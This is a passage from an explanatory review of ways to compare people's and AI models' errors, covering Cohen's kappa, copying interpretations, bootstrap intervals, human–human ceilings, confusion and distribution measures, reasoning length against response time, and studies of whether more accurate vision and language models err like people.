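| Noisy Student | 83% | 76.4% | 0.169 |
| CLIP | 71% | 75.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 56% | 66.5% | 0.208 |

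Noisy Student had the highest raw agreement with people of all 52 models, but only seven models had a lower κ. Its raw agreement was high because both the model and people were often right. All the models had κ values between 0.138 and 0.281, and people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them.

The average combines two different results. On five of the sets (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue conflict and blurred pictures), a model's accuracy predicted its κ with people almost perfectly. On the other twelve, more accurate models agreed with people no better than less accurate ones. The cap may explain part of this difference. People outperformed the models on the five sets, so a more accurate model was closer to human accuracy and had a higher cap. On the other twelve, many models already outperformed people, so greater accuracy moved them further from human accuracy.

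On sketches, CLIP and some other models trained on a lot of data agreed with people more than with standard networks. Most of the other models made similar errors, whatever their design. The team suspected that these models had learned the same shortcuts from the same training pictures. To test this, they compared ResNet-50 with VGG-16, which has a different design but was trained on the same pictures, and with a second ResNet-50 trained on pictures repainted in other styles. On sketches, κ was 0.74 with VGG-16 and 0.44 with the other ResNet-50. On line drawings, the values were 0.68 and 0.10, but on silhouettes the difference almost disappeared, at 0.71 and 0.67. Overall, these results support the idea that training data matter more than design, although differences in accuracy could also have lowered some of the values.

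*LAION-C* (2025), a newer benchmark of altered pictures for models trained on web data, reports κ between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45. Because its pictures are different, and κ depends on how hard the pictures are for people and for models, we can't tell from this range whether models have become more humanlike since CLIP's 0.281.

### κ as copying

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) offer a more concrete way to read κ. They describe a hypothetical model that copies the person's result on some items, so that it is right when the person was right and wrong when the person was wrong. On all other items, it ignores the person and is right or wrong at random. Real models in these experiments never saw people's answers, so copying is just a way to describe how similar two sets of results are. If the person and the model have the same accuracy,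 κ equals the share of results that the model copies.

If their accuracies differ, κ is the copied share multiplied by a correction factor f:

κ = p_copy × f, where f = [1 − p₁² − (1 − p₁)²] / (1 − c_exp)

Here p₁ is the accuracy of the person, whose results the model copies. In the example with 100 items, f is (1 − 0.64 − 0.04) / 0.38, or about 0.84, so a κ of 0.47 means that the model copies about 0.47 / 0.84, or 56%, of the person's results. As a check, copying 56 results from someone who is right 80% of the time gives the model about 45 right answers. To reach 70, it has to get another 25 right among the remaining 44 items.

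The same reasoning explains the cap of 0.74. At that value, the model copies 87.5% of the results. This gives it 70 right answers, so it must get every other item wrong. If it copied more, it would score above 70%.

The copied share depends on who copies whom. If the person copied the model, the same κ of 0.47 would mean that they copied only 43% of the results. κ is the same in both directions, so a researcher who reports a copied share has to say whose results are the reference. In human–model comparisons, it makes sense to use the person's results as the reference, because researchers want to judge many models against the same people.

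When the reference person gets exactly half the items right, f is 1 whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend choosing items on which people score 50%, so that κ can be read as a copied share for every model. The cap still applies, though: a model that scores 90% cannot copy more than 20% of the results of a person who scores 50%, because copying more would push its error rate above 10%. So a low κ could still come from a model that finds the same things hard as people do but is much better at them.

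### How certain is a value of κ?

A few items can change κ a lot, so a single value needs a confidence interval. Klein and colleagues use the bootstrap. From 100 trials, they would draw 100 at random with replacement, so that some trials appear more than once and others not at all. They would then calculate κ for this new set and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For the κ of 0.47 in the 100-item example, a standard approximation gives an interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. With 1,000 items in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.41 to 0.53.

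In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials, roughly the difference between people and models in the 52-model study. Ollikka and colleagues' rotated-object comparison also reported κ without intervals, and so did *LAION-C*, according to Klein and colleagues.

Scores near 0% or 100% also cause problems for κ. If one system gets everything right and the other doesn't, κ is always 0. If a person scores 80%, a perfect model agrees with them on 80% of the items, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance. If both are perfect, κ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Even when neither system is perfect, a short test may contain no items that one of them misses. Each such test gives a κ of 0, so the average over many short tests falls below the true value. The same happens when a system is almost always wrong. On the 160 line drawings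 from 2020, people scored 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, close to both extremes.

To test whether two systems agree more than chance predicts, Klein and colleagues simulate pairs of systems with the observed accuracies and unrelated errors, and count how often these pairs produce a κ as far from zero as the real one. They applied this test to CLIP and the people in the 2021 study and found significant agreement in most conditions.

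Klein and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for all 52 models, repeating every averaging step for each bootstrap sample. The main result held, as people still agreed with one another more than with any model. The order of the models was less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They then ranked the models again in each of 10,000 bootstrap samples and compared each ranking with the original using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that switch. τ averaged 0.88, so about 94% of pairs kept their order. The broad ranking is therefore fairly stable, and a difference between a model near the top and one near the bottom is probably real, though a difference between neighbours may not be.

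Overlapping intervals can also make two models look harder to tell apart than they are. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, point out that all models in such a study are tested on the same pictures. If a bootstrap sample contains many pictures that suit people and models alike, it tends to raise κ for every model. It is better to calculate the difference in κ between two models in each sample and put an interval around that difference. Some of the differences that Klein and colleagues call unresolved might be resolved this way.

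Resampling trials does not show what would happen with different people. Athreya and Malladi acknowledge that their intervals treat the human answers as fixed. Some of the 2021 sets have only four people, so one unusual person could change the results.

### Choosing the number and difficulty of trials

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per person or model, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. This range avoids the problems near 100% and keeps people motivated, because they succeed most of the time. The 2020 study had enough trials with its cue conflict pictures (1,280), but the networks' accuracy was far below the recommended level. In the 2021 study, individual conditions had between 160 and 640 pictures, so only the averages over many conditions have reasonably narrow intervals.

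The recommended 75% conflicts with their own argument for a human reference at 50%. Suppose that people score 75% and that three models each copy the human result on half of the items. By the formula, κ is 0.42 for a model that scores 60%, 0.50 for one that scores 75% and 0.58 for one that scores 85%. The most accurate model looks most human, although all three copy equally often. If people scored 50%, models that copied equally often would have the same κ whatever their accuracy.

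Klein and colleagues do not say how to choose between the two recommendations, but the number of answer options settles some cases. With two options, people who score 50% may be guessing, in which case their errors are useless as a reference. With 16 categories, guessing gives only about 6%, so people who score 50% still recognize many of the items. A test with two options should therefore aim for about 75%, and a test with many options can go lower if participants will tolerate the difficulty. In either case, researchers can also report the copied share, calculated from κ and the two accuracies. The 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58 in the example would then all become 50%.

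### The human–human ceiling

People do not agree perfectly with each other, so a model can behave like a person without reaching a κ of 1. Two people agreed with a κ of 0.331 on cue conflict pictures. Researchers therefore calculate κ for every pair of people and use the average as a reference, called the human–human ceiling.

Athreya and Malladi calculated it for ten people on 80 silhouettes from the same experiment. The average over the 45 pairs was 0.489, but single pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Some of this spread comes from differences in accuracy, which ranged from 59% to 84%. Because pairs vary this much, a ceiling based on two or three people could be far from the ten-person average.

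The result also depends on whether a researcher compares a model with individuals or with the group. Suppose a test has 70 easy items, which any given person has a 90% chance of getting right, and 30 hard items, where the chance is 30%. People's lapses and lucky guesses are independent of one another. A model gets all the easy items right and all the hard ones wrong. On each item, most people in a large group do the same.

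| Comparison | κ |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.38 |
| The model and one person | 0.61 |
| One person and the majority | 0.61 |
| The model and the majority | 1 |

A majority vote removes individual lapses, so it is easier to match than a person is. If a researcher scored the model against the majority and then compared its score of 1 with the 0.38 for two people, the model would seem to agree with people almost three times as much as they agree with each other. The researcher should instead compare the model's score with 0.61, the score of a single person against the majority. Geirhos and colleagues criticized earlier studies for combining people's answers before measuring consistency, and calculated κ with each person separately.

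Even then, the model in the example scores 0.61, above the human–human ceiling of 0.38. It has no lapses, so it predicts each person better than another person can. The ceiling is therefore a useful reference but not a true maximum. A model that exceeds it need not be more humanlike than people are, and it may lack the random variation that is part of how people respond.

Athreya and Malladi compare a model with the share of people who got each item right, rather than with the majority vote. If 90% of people are right on an item, a model that is also right scores 0.9 for agreement on that item. The observed agreement then equals the average of the model's agreement with each person, so only the correction for chance can make κ differ from the κ found by scoring against each person and averaging. Across the 45 models in their study, the difference was at most 0.013.

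They also checked whether the group was easier to match than an individual by scoring each person against the other nine. The average was 0.487, almost the same as the 0.489 for pairs, so they concluded that a model gains no advantage from this method. But the two numbers had to be close, because with this kind of pooling, agreement with the nine is the average of nine pairwise agreements. The check also doesn't address the advantage a model has from making no random lapses. This matters because a few of the newest models in their study reach or slightly pass the ceiling.

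According to *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024), the Brain-Score benchmark combines measures of similarity to several visual areas of the brain with measures of behaviour, including error consistency. For error consistency, it uses the human data from the 2021 study and divides each model's κ in each condition by the ceiling, which is the human–human κ for that condition. A model with a κ of 0.2 where people have 0.4 would score 0.5. This makes conditions easier to compare, but if people barely agree in some condition, a small change in a model's κ produces a large change in its score.

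Klein and colleagues undid the division and estimated confidence intervals for the 30 models on Brain-Score with the highest κ. A version of CLIP came first again, but the intervals below it were so wide that any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. These intervals are rough because Brain-Score had not kept the models' answers to individual pictures. Klein and colleagues had to simulate the answers with the copying model, assuming that each model's accuracy was halfway between the lowest and highest values its κ allowed. If benchmarks stored those answers, anyone could calculate proper intervals and test whether two models really differ.

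## Comparing more than right and wrong

κ uses only whether each answer was right or wrong. Researchers need other measures to compare which wrong answers people and models give, how a group's answers spread over the options and how long people take to answer.

### Which wrong answer

A confusion matrix has a row for each correct answer and a column for each answer given. The cell in row i and column j holds the share of items with correct answer i that received answer j:

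M_ij = n_ij / n_i

Suppose a person and a model each label ten pictures of cats and miss the same three.

| Ten cats | "Cat" | "Dog" | "Car" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Model | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |

κ is 1 here, but the rows show that the person confuses cats with a similar animal and the model does not. To compare two full matrices, researchers can correlate the cells that hold errors.

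The confusion matrix pools all pictures in a category, such as cats, so two systems can have identical matrices without missing any of the same pictures. Estimating it reliably also takes many errors. With 16 categories there are 240 possible confusions, and the average person in Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 study made about 280 errors on the cue conflict pictures, little more than one per possible confusion.

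Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare chosen answers item by item instead. They developed their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (κₚ), to study language models that grade or train one another. It uses the formula for κ but defines observed and chance agreement differently:

c_obs = average over items of Σ p₁(a) × p₂(a)

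c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (n − 1)

Here p₁(a) is the probability that system 1 assigns to answer a, p̄₁ is the average probability it assigns to the correct answer, and n is the number of options. The sum is the chance that the two systems would give the same answer if each drew one at random from its own probabilities. A person who gives a single answer counts as assigning it a probability of 1.

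Suppose a person and a model answer 100 questions with four options each, and both miss the same 20. Their κ is 1, even if they choose the same wrong answer on only five of the 20. They would then agree on 85 questions, with chance agreement of 0.65 and a κₚ of 0.57. Goel and colleagues illustrate this flaw in κ with two models that are always wrong in different ways, and they give κ as 1. The formula divides by zero for those models, but the flaw is real whenever two systems miss the same items and get others right.

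The chance-agreement term in κₚ assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. In a real test, one wrong answer may attract nearly everyone who doesn't know the right one. Two systems with little else in common would then both choose it, and κₚ would count this as similarity beyond chance.

### How answers spread

Suppose people split 60/30/10 across three answers. Two people drawn at random agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). A model that always gives the most popular answer agrees with a random person 60% of the time, which is above the human–human ceiling.

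The correction for chance in κₚ does not prevent this. Suppose people split 60/30/10 on every question, and the most popular answer is correct on half the questions and the second most popular on the other half. A model that reproduces the split exactly gets a κₚ of 0.16, and one that always gives the most popular answer gets 0.37.

Total variation distance compares the two distributions directly:

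TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|

The distance is ½ × (0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.4 for the model that always gives the first answer, so 40% of its answers would have to change to match people's. The distance is 0 for the model that reproduces the split.

Even that model would not score 0, because researchers only see a sample of people. On average it would be about 0.15 away from the answers of ten people and 0.05 away from those of a hundred. Researchers therefore need to know how far apart the answers of two groups of people of the same size would be. The distance is also small for any accurate model when the items are easy, since a model that is always right is only 0.05 away from people who are right 95% of the time. All differences count equally in this measure, so calling a wolf a dog adds as much to the distance as calling it a car.

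### Repeated runs are not different people

To estimate the distribution of a model's answers, researchers often ask it the same question many times. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* describes two such studies, one with ChatGPT 3.5 and one with ChatGPT 4. Each study ran 240 queries and treated every query as one "participant".

240 people differ in what they know and how they read a question, and those differences persist across questions. When the same model answers 240 times, the variation comes mostly from random draws, whose spread depends on the temperature setting. With more runs, we can estimate more precisely how that model behaves in that setting, but not how other models behave.

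Looking at one question at a time can hide differences between people and a model. Suppose 60% of people answer A to each of two questions, and they are the same people both times. A model that answers A to each question independently with a probability of 60% matches people on both questions. But it answers A twice in only 36% of runs, compared with 60% of people.

Testing many different models is closer to testing many people, although models often learn from similar data, so they are not independent either. Goel and colleagues found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

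### Which items are hard

If many people answer each item, researchers can calculate the share who get it right and correlate these shares with a model's scores on the same items. Chance differences between small groups of people lower this correlation, even for a perfect model. A common correction divides by how well each side predicts itself:

r_corrected = r(people, model) / √(r(people, people) × r(model, model))

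To estimate r(people, people), researchers split the participants into two halves, correlate the halves' scores, and adjust for the smaller size of each half. If r(people, model) is 0.45, r(people, people) is 0.64, and the model always gives the same output, the corrected correlation is 0.45 / √0.64, or about 0.56.

When reliability is low, the correction becomes unstable. A reliability of 0.04 would turn a correlation of 0.15 into 0.75, and small errors in the reliability estimate can push the result above 1. A correlation also doesn't reflect differences in overall score, so a model that scores 30 points below people on every item correlates with them perfectly.

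In 2018, Rajalingham and colleagues used a correction of this kind to compare people, monkeys and image networks. The networks predicted which kinds of object people confused, but did not predict well which individual pictures people found hard.

### Response time and reasoning length

Psychologists have long used response time as a sign of effort. A model's running time depends on the hardware, so researchers count the tokens the model writes before answering. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) found that this number predicts how long people take. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes the seven types of problem in the study. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and puzzles with coloured grids took the most.

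The usual measure is the correlation between the logarithms of the number of tokens a model generates and human response time. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that for DeepSeek-R1 this correlation averaged 0.57 within problem types and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The second figure is less impressive than it looks because it rests on only seven points, and some differences between types are easy to predict, such as grid puzzles taking longer than sums.

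Suppose three problems take people 2, 4 and 8 seconds. One model uses 100, 200 and 400 tokens on them, and another uses 1,000, 1,100 and 1,210. On log scales, the correlation between people's time and token count is 1 for both models. But from the easiest problem to the hardest, people's time quadruples, while the second model's token count grows by only 21%. Researchers should also report the slope, which would show this difference.

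Longer questions also take longer to read. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the length of an item correlated with response time at 0.67. The study therefore used partial correlations, which remove what a third variable z can predict:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If tokens and response times correlate at 0.50, and length correlates with response time at 0.67 and with tokens at 0.60, the partial correlation between tokens and response times, controlling for length, is only about 0.17. In the actual study, the relation held after this correction for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, among others.

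The relation doesn't hold for every task. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found it in three models making content moderation decisions. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared reasoning length and response times on 50 items with invented words, and found a positive relation for OpenAI's o4-mini but no general correspondence across models.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) question whether reasoning length measures effort. They varied how much GPT-OSS-120B reasoned on six of the original tasks, from none to high effort, and accuracy barely changed on five of them. On 12 addition problems, people took longer with two-digit numbers than with one-digit numbers, but the model used about as many tokens for both. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the model learned from examples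 in which harder problems had longer solutions, and simply reproduces that pattern.

Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models at three effort settings. Within each task, reasoning length correlated with people's response times, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.91 that barely changed with the effort setting. They conclude that models learn during training how to divide their effort between problems. But the setting also hardly changed the length of the reasoning, especially in arithmetic, and by their own criterion a constant correlation is weak evidence if the manipulation did not work.

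Their detailed arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums, for example with and without carrying a digit, and the models wrote more for the harder ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. Since the three settings produced such similar reasoning, this is closer to 16 comparisons made three times. Still, it draws on 168 problems and makes the result from 12 problems look less typical. Carrying a digit slowed people significantly when the problem was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. These comparisons mostly show only the direction of each difference, so they do not establish that the models' effort rose as steeply as people's.

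The spread of a model's answers can also predict how long people take to respond. Its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is 1.3 bits for a 60/30/10 split and 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. According to Hick's law, people respond more slowly when entropy is higher. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* tested this on nearly four million response times with Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Statistical models based on Centaur's entropies accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 77% for established cognitive models. Both figures include variance that random effects account for, so the gap between them is more informative than the 87%. If a model always gives the same answer to each item, its entropy is 0 on all of them and can't predict which ones people answer more slowly, even if some are much harder for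 people than others.

### The size of an effect

In psychology experiments, researchers usually change one thing and measure what happens. They can do the same with a model and compare the size of the effect in the model and in people. That size is the average score in one condition minus the average in the other.

In *When fast logic meets slow belief*, people judged arguments such as "All birds can fly, penguins are birds, so penguins can fly," which is logically valid but has a false conclusion. They had to decide either whether the conclusion followed or whether it was believable. They were right 83% of the time when logic and belief led to the same answer, and 68% of the time when the two conflicted.

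Suppose a model scores 98% and 95% in the same two conditions. The effect on the model is 3 percentage points, a fifth of the effect on people. But the model's effect is slightly larger when measured in odds, because the odds of a right answer fall by a factor of 2.6 for the model (from 49 to 19) and 2.3 for people (from about 4.9 to 2.1). Neither scale is the correct one, so a claim about relative size should hold on both. Psychologists often divide the effect by the standard deviation, but this raises the problem of repeated runs again, since a model's runs vary for different reasons than people do.

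An effect can also change with the reasoning budget. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* reports that more reasoning can make the strongest models less sensitive to nudges such as a preselected option.

Comparing effects is useful even when a model's overall accuracy is very different from people's. In 2022, Ishita Dasgupta, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues used this approach to study content effects, in which an argument's subject matter changes how people judge its logic. They found that language models, like people, accept a conclusion more readily when it is believable. Until then, many had taken such errors as a sign that models do not reason the way people do.

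### Everyday problems that differ in a detail

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked for content effects outside formal logic. They wrote 433 short problems about everyday situations, such as "Chicago is North of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is BLANK Ali." Each problem had two possible answers, in this case "North of" and "South of". The problems covered 11 categories, each with some problems that required inferring the outcome of an event and others that required inferring its cause. The analysis included 46 language models and 142 people recruited online, who each answered 55 problems.

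People got 71% right. They did better with compass directions when the problem mentioned a distant place such as Chicago (64%) than a nearby object such as a painting (58%), although turning around doesn't change the compass direction of either.

A second set of problems changed only one noun. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder. Guessing between the two options would give about 50%, so nearly everyone must have taken the story to mean that the stew was heating up. A listener could reasonably assume that nobody would mention the stove unless it mattered, so this may not be a failure of reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, but the content effect is large whether or not one accepts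 the answer key.

For the open models, the researchers measured how strongly each preferred the right answer to the wrong one. Google's gemma-4-12b matched people best. Its preferences correlated with people's accuracy at 0.89 across the 22 combinations of category and question type, with each combination averaged over about 20 problems. Across individual problems that differed only in a noun, the correlation was 0.40. As with Rajalingham and colleagues' image networks, the match was much closer for kinds of problem than for individual ones, although the two correlations come from different sets of problems.

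Studdiford and Lupyan also compared gemma-4-12b with a human–human ceiling. In 15 of the 22 combinations, the model correlated with individual participants as well as participants did with one another. Each comparison used a small set of problems, so a real difference could easily go undetected. The researchers also repeated problems later in the session for a second group of people, who tended to make the same errors, so inattention doesn't explain most errors.

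DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% of the problems right, well above people, and their answers predicted people's accuracy less well. But DeepSeek-R1 wrote longer reasoning for problems that people more often got wrong, after the researchers controlled for category and question type. The length of its reasoning helped predict how hard people found problems where its answers did not.

### Kinds of error on 56 puzzles

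The measures based on answer options don't work well when people can produce any answer. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles like those in Mitchell's study, solvers must draw the new grid themselves. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared wrong answers to these puzzles by looking for the rule behind each one.

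The researchers started with a short program that solves the puzzle. A language model then proposed changes to a few lines, and they kept a changed program only if it produced the same wrong grid as people did, give or take two cells. In one puzzle, the solver has to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A program that instead colours the rightmost shape red reproduces the most frequent human error. That rule also fits the first two of the three examples, which suggests how people could have come to believe it.

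A language model sorted the programs into seven kinds of error, plus a category for the rest. The researchers compared people's first attempts with answers from Qwen3.5-27B and from GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings. They used only the 56 puzzles on which people and all four model versions made errors, so that differences between puzzles would not be mistaken for differences in reasoning.

The most common error in all groups was using the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity. People's and models' wrong rules also tended to be simpler than the right ones. The table compares the model versions on the 56 puzzles, except for accuracy, which is measured on all 400 puzzles in the test. People's accuracy was 60%.

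| | Accuracy | Errors from using the wrong feature | How much shorter the programs were than controls | Telling its errors from people's (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 64% | 12% | 0.58–0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 62% | 19% | 0.57–0.63 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 49% | 23% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 43% | 29% | 0.74–0.77 |

The last column comes from classifiers that LeGris and colleagues trained to tell human errors from model errors. Their only input for each error was a count of the operations the program had gained or lost. With all the models pooled, the classifiers reached an AUC of 0.65 to 0.69 (0.5 is chance), which means that given one human and one model error on the same puzzle, they correctly identified the model's about two times in three. No single operation was enough to identify a model's error. Extra arithmetic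 appeared in about 5% of human errors and 10–16% of model errors, while people more often skipped a drawing or recolouring step.

The classifiers could tell the errors of GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort from people's better than chance, even though the errors fell into similar categories. Across all the puzzles with explained errors, using the wrong feature accounted for 45% of people's errors and 46% of the model's, while 22% of people's errors and 23% of the model's fit none of the seven kinds.

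The classifiers did worse on the two model versions that were more accurate than people, and their results there were not reliably above chance. This does not show that those versions made humanlike errors. The classifiers had only 197 and 236 errors from these versions as training data, compared with 714 and 991 from the other two, and LeGris and colleagues warn against attributing the difference to accuracy alone. A classifier with more data or richer features might succeed.

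The order of the examples affected people more consistently than models. When wrong rules fit only some of the examples, people's rules on the 400 puzzles fit the first ones in 41% of cases and the last ones in 17%. On the 56 shared puzzles, only GPT-OSS-120B at high effort showed a similar pattern, at 36% and 22%. Across all the puzzles, however, GPT-OSS-120B's rules fit the first examples more often than the last at every effort setting (40% and 25% at medium effort, for example), and only Qwen3.5-27B showed no preference, at 29% and 28%. The difference between people and models therefore depends partly on which puzzles are included. Puzzle designers may also put simpler examples first, and a rule that misses a later exception would then fit the early ones regardless of how the solver worked.

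These results cover only the errors that a program could reproduce, which were about half of people's errors and 51% to 63% of each model version's. The method could replace or remove lines but not add any, so it probably missed rules more complicated than the right one. When the researchers tested it on errors of known kinds, it labeled only 65% to 76% of them correctly.

People and models mostly failed on different puzzles, and restricting the comparison to 56 shared puzzles also removed this large difference. Across all 400 puzzles, people's success rates correlated with each model version's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the model versions correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. Noise could explain part of the low correlation with people, since each model's rate comes from ten answers per puzzle. But even if both sets of rates had a reliability of only 0.6, the corrected correlation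 would be between 0.50 and 0.57.

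## Whether more accurate models make more human errors

When image classifiers were much less accurate than people, the more accurate ones usually behaved more like people. Similarly, language models that were better at predicting text were also better at predicting how long people take to read each word. Now that models have caught up with people on many tests, both relationships have weakened, and on some measures reversed.

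### Forty-five models and eighty silhouettes

Gestalt psychology studies how people organize what they see into wholes, for example by grouping similar things or completing a shape. Athreya and Malladi tested whether 45 vision models do the same. Fifteen were encoders, which turn a picture into a list of numbers, and seven were open vision-language models, which anyone can download. The other 23 were closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

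Only one of the study's four tasks can separate accuracy from human-likeness. The models assigned each of 80 black silhouettes to one of 16 object categories, and the study compared their answers with those of ten people from an earlier experiment, who were right 72% of the time. Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those 34 reached the human–human ceiling of 0.489 for human-likeness.

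| | Accuracy | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85% | 0.493 |
| CLIP (encoder) | 75% | 0.453 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open) | 70% | 0.452 |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 84% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 0.329 |
| ViT-B/16 (encoder) | 76% | 0.218 |
| BEiT (encoder) | 36% | 0.172 |

The rankings by accuracy and by κ correlated at only 0.38. That correlation comes mostly from weak models such as BEiT, which did badly on both. It is about zero when we recalculate it from the published scores for just the 34 models that beat people.

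However, eighty images are too few to rank these 34 models reliably by accuracy. The models all got between 57 and 67 images right, and for at least 21 of them, the 95% interval for accuracy includes the human accuracy of 72%. With scores this close together, chance could hide a real relation between accuracy and κ.

One or two of the four models that reached the ceiling may also have done so by chance, since the four are the highest of 45 noisy values. GPT-5.4 Pro barely reached it, and the study left out six silhouettes for which that model gave no usable answer.

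The scoring may also have favoured the models, because a model without random lapses can match the panel of ten people better than one person matches another. When Athreya and Malladi scored each person against the other nine, κ ranged from 0.313 to 0.616. The four models fall within that range, so they agree with the panel about as well as its more typical members do. The other 30 models that beat human accuracy had the same advantage but still fell short of the ceiling, with a median κ at 78% of it. The finding that accuracy does not guarantee human-like errors is therefore more convincing than the finding that four models have reached parity.

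Here, "more accurate than people" means more accurate than people who saw each silhouette for only a fifth of a second. The encoders also used a classifier built from 80 other silhouettes in the same set.

### A different leader for each task

Silhouettes were meant to test closure, or completing an incomplete shape, but a filled silhouette has no gaps to complete. The other three tasks tested grouping by similarity. Models picked the odd one out of three objects (500 items) or three chart colours (120 items), and counted the colours in 40 scatterplots. In the two odd-one-out tasks, the right answer is the one most people chose, so a model can't be accurate without being human-like.

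Model rankings on the four tasks agreed only loosely, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.62. Claude Opus 4.6, the most human-like model on silhouettes, matched people on 40% of the object items, compared with 39% for always picking the same position. The best model on the object task, GPT-5.5, matched people on 56%. When a new group of people took the test, their majority choice matched the first group's on 86% of items.

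An encoder's training affected its results. DINOv2, trained on unlabelled pictures, was the best encoder on colours. CLIP, trained on captioned pictures, was the best on objects and had the highest κ of any encoder on silhouettes. BEiT and MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, had the lowest κ of all 45 models. But both got fewer than 40% of the silhouettes right, and at that accuracy their κ with people could not have been much above 0.4, regardless of training.

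The closed models did better as a group than the open ones. Ten of the 23 beat every encoder on objects, while none of the seven open models did better than always picking the same position. The open models had at most 8 billion parameters, so size could explain part of the gap. Results also varied within a model family. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 had κ values of 0.329 and 0.389 on silhouettes, well below their predecessor's 0.589, though with only 80 images this difference could also be due to chance.

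No model family showed the human pattern in counting. Earlier research suggests that people can tell apart about 6 to 12 colour groups in a chart, but the models' accuracy did not change consistently around that range.

### Accuracy and the visual brain

Researchers can also compare a network's internal activity with a brain's. They show the same pictures to a network and a monkey, find the weighted sum of the network's units that best matches each neuron's responses, and test the match on new pictures. In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained only to recognize objects predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late visual area important for object recognition. For some years, networks that recognized objects more accurately also predicted these responses better.

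Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, argue that improving networks' accuracy no longer brings them closer to the brain. On the Brain-Score benchmark, more accurate networks better predicted the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Networks at that level explained roughly half of the variation in the responses. Above it, the fit declined as accuracy rose.

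They found a similar turning point in neural recordings from monkeys looking at different parts of natural photographs. Of the hundreds of networks they tested, 111 were about as accurate as people on a relabelled version of ImageNet, and four were more accurate. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted the neurons' responses no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data tended to fit the recordings better, but training data, size and architecture did not explain the differences in fit among the more accurate ones.

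The third measure compares which parts of a picture people and networks use to recognize an object. In an online game called ClickMe, people taught a network to recognize objects by highlighting the parts they considered most informative. Linsley and colleagues compared the highlighted parts with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. A network trained to resist adversarial perturbations matched people best, and more accurate networks matched them much less. Some relied on backgrounds or watermarks, which can help classify pictures from the internet but are not part of the object.

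None of the three measures compares errors. Both kinds of map are also indirect. People highlight what they think would help a learner, which may differ from what they use themselves in a quick glance. The trend lines for neural fit follow only the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, so they don't describe the typical network.

By contrast, the evidence on errors and confusions suggests that more accurate models do become more human-like, at least up to a point. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) trained and tested more than 600 networks, varying size and training data separately. Earlier comparisons had used whatever networks were available. As computation increased, neural fit levelled off at 0.48 out of a maximum of 1, but the similarity between the networks' confusions and those of primates kept rising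 along with accuracy.

They describe that rise with a curve:

S = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

Here S is the similarity of the confusions and C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. The curve approaches a perfect score of 1 so slowly that halving the remaining distance takes 2^(1/0.06), or about 100,000, times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curve may not hold beyond the sizes they tested. The behavioural test used only 240 pictures, and the networks first got a new classifier trained on 2,160 labelled pictures.

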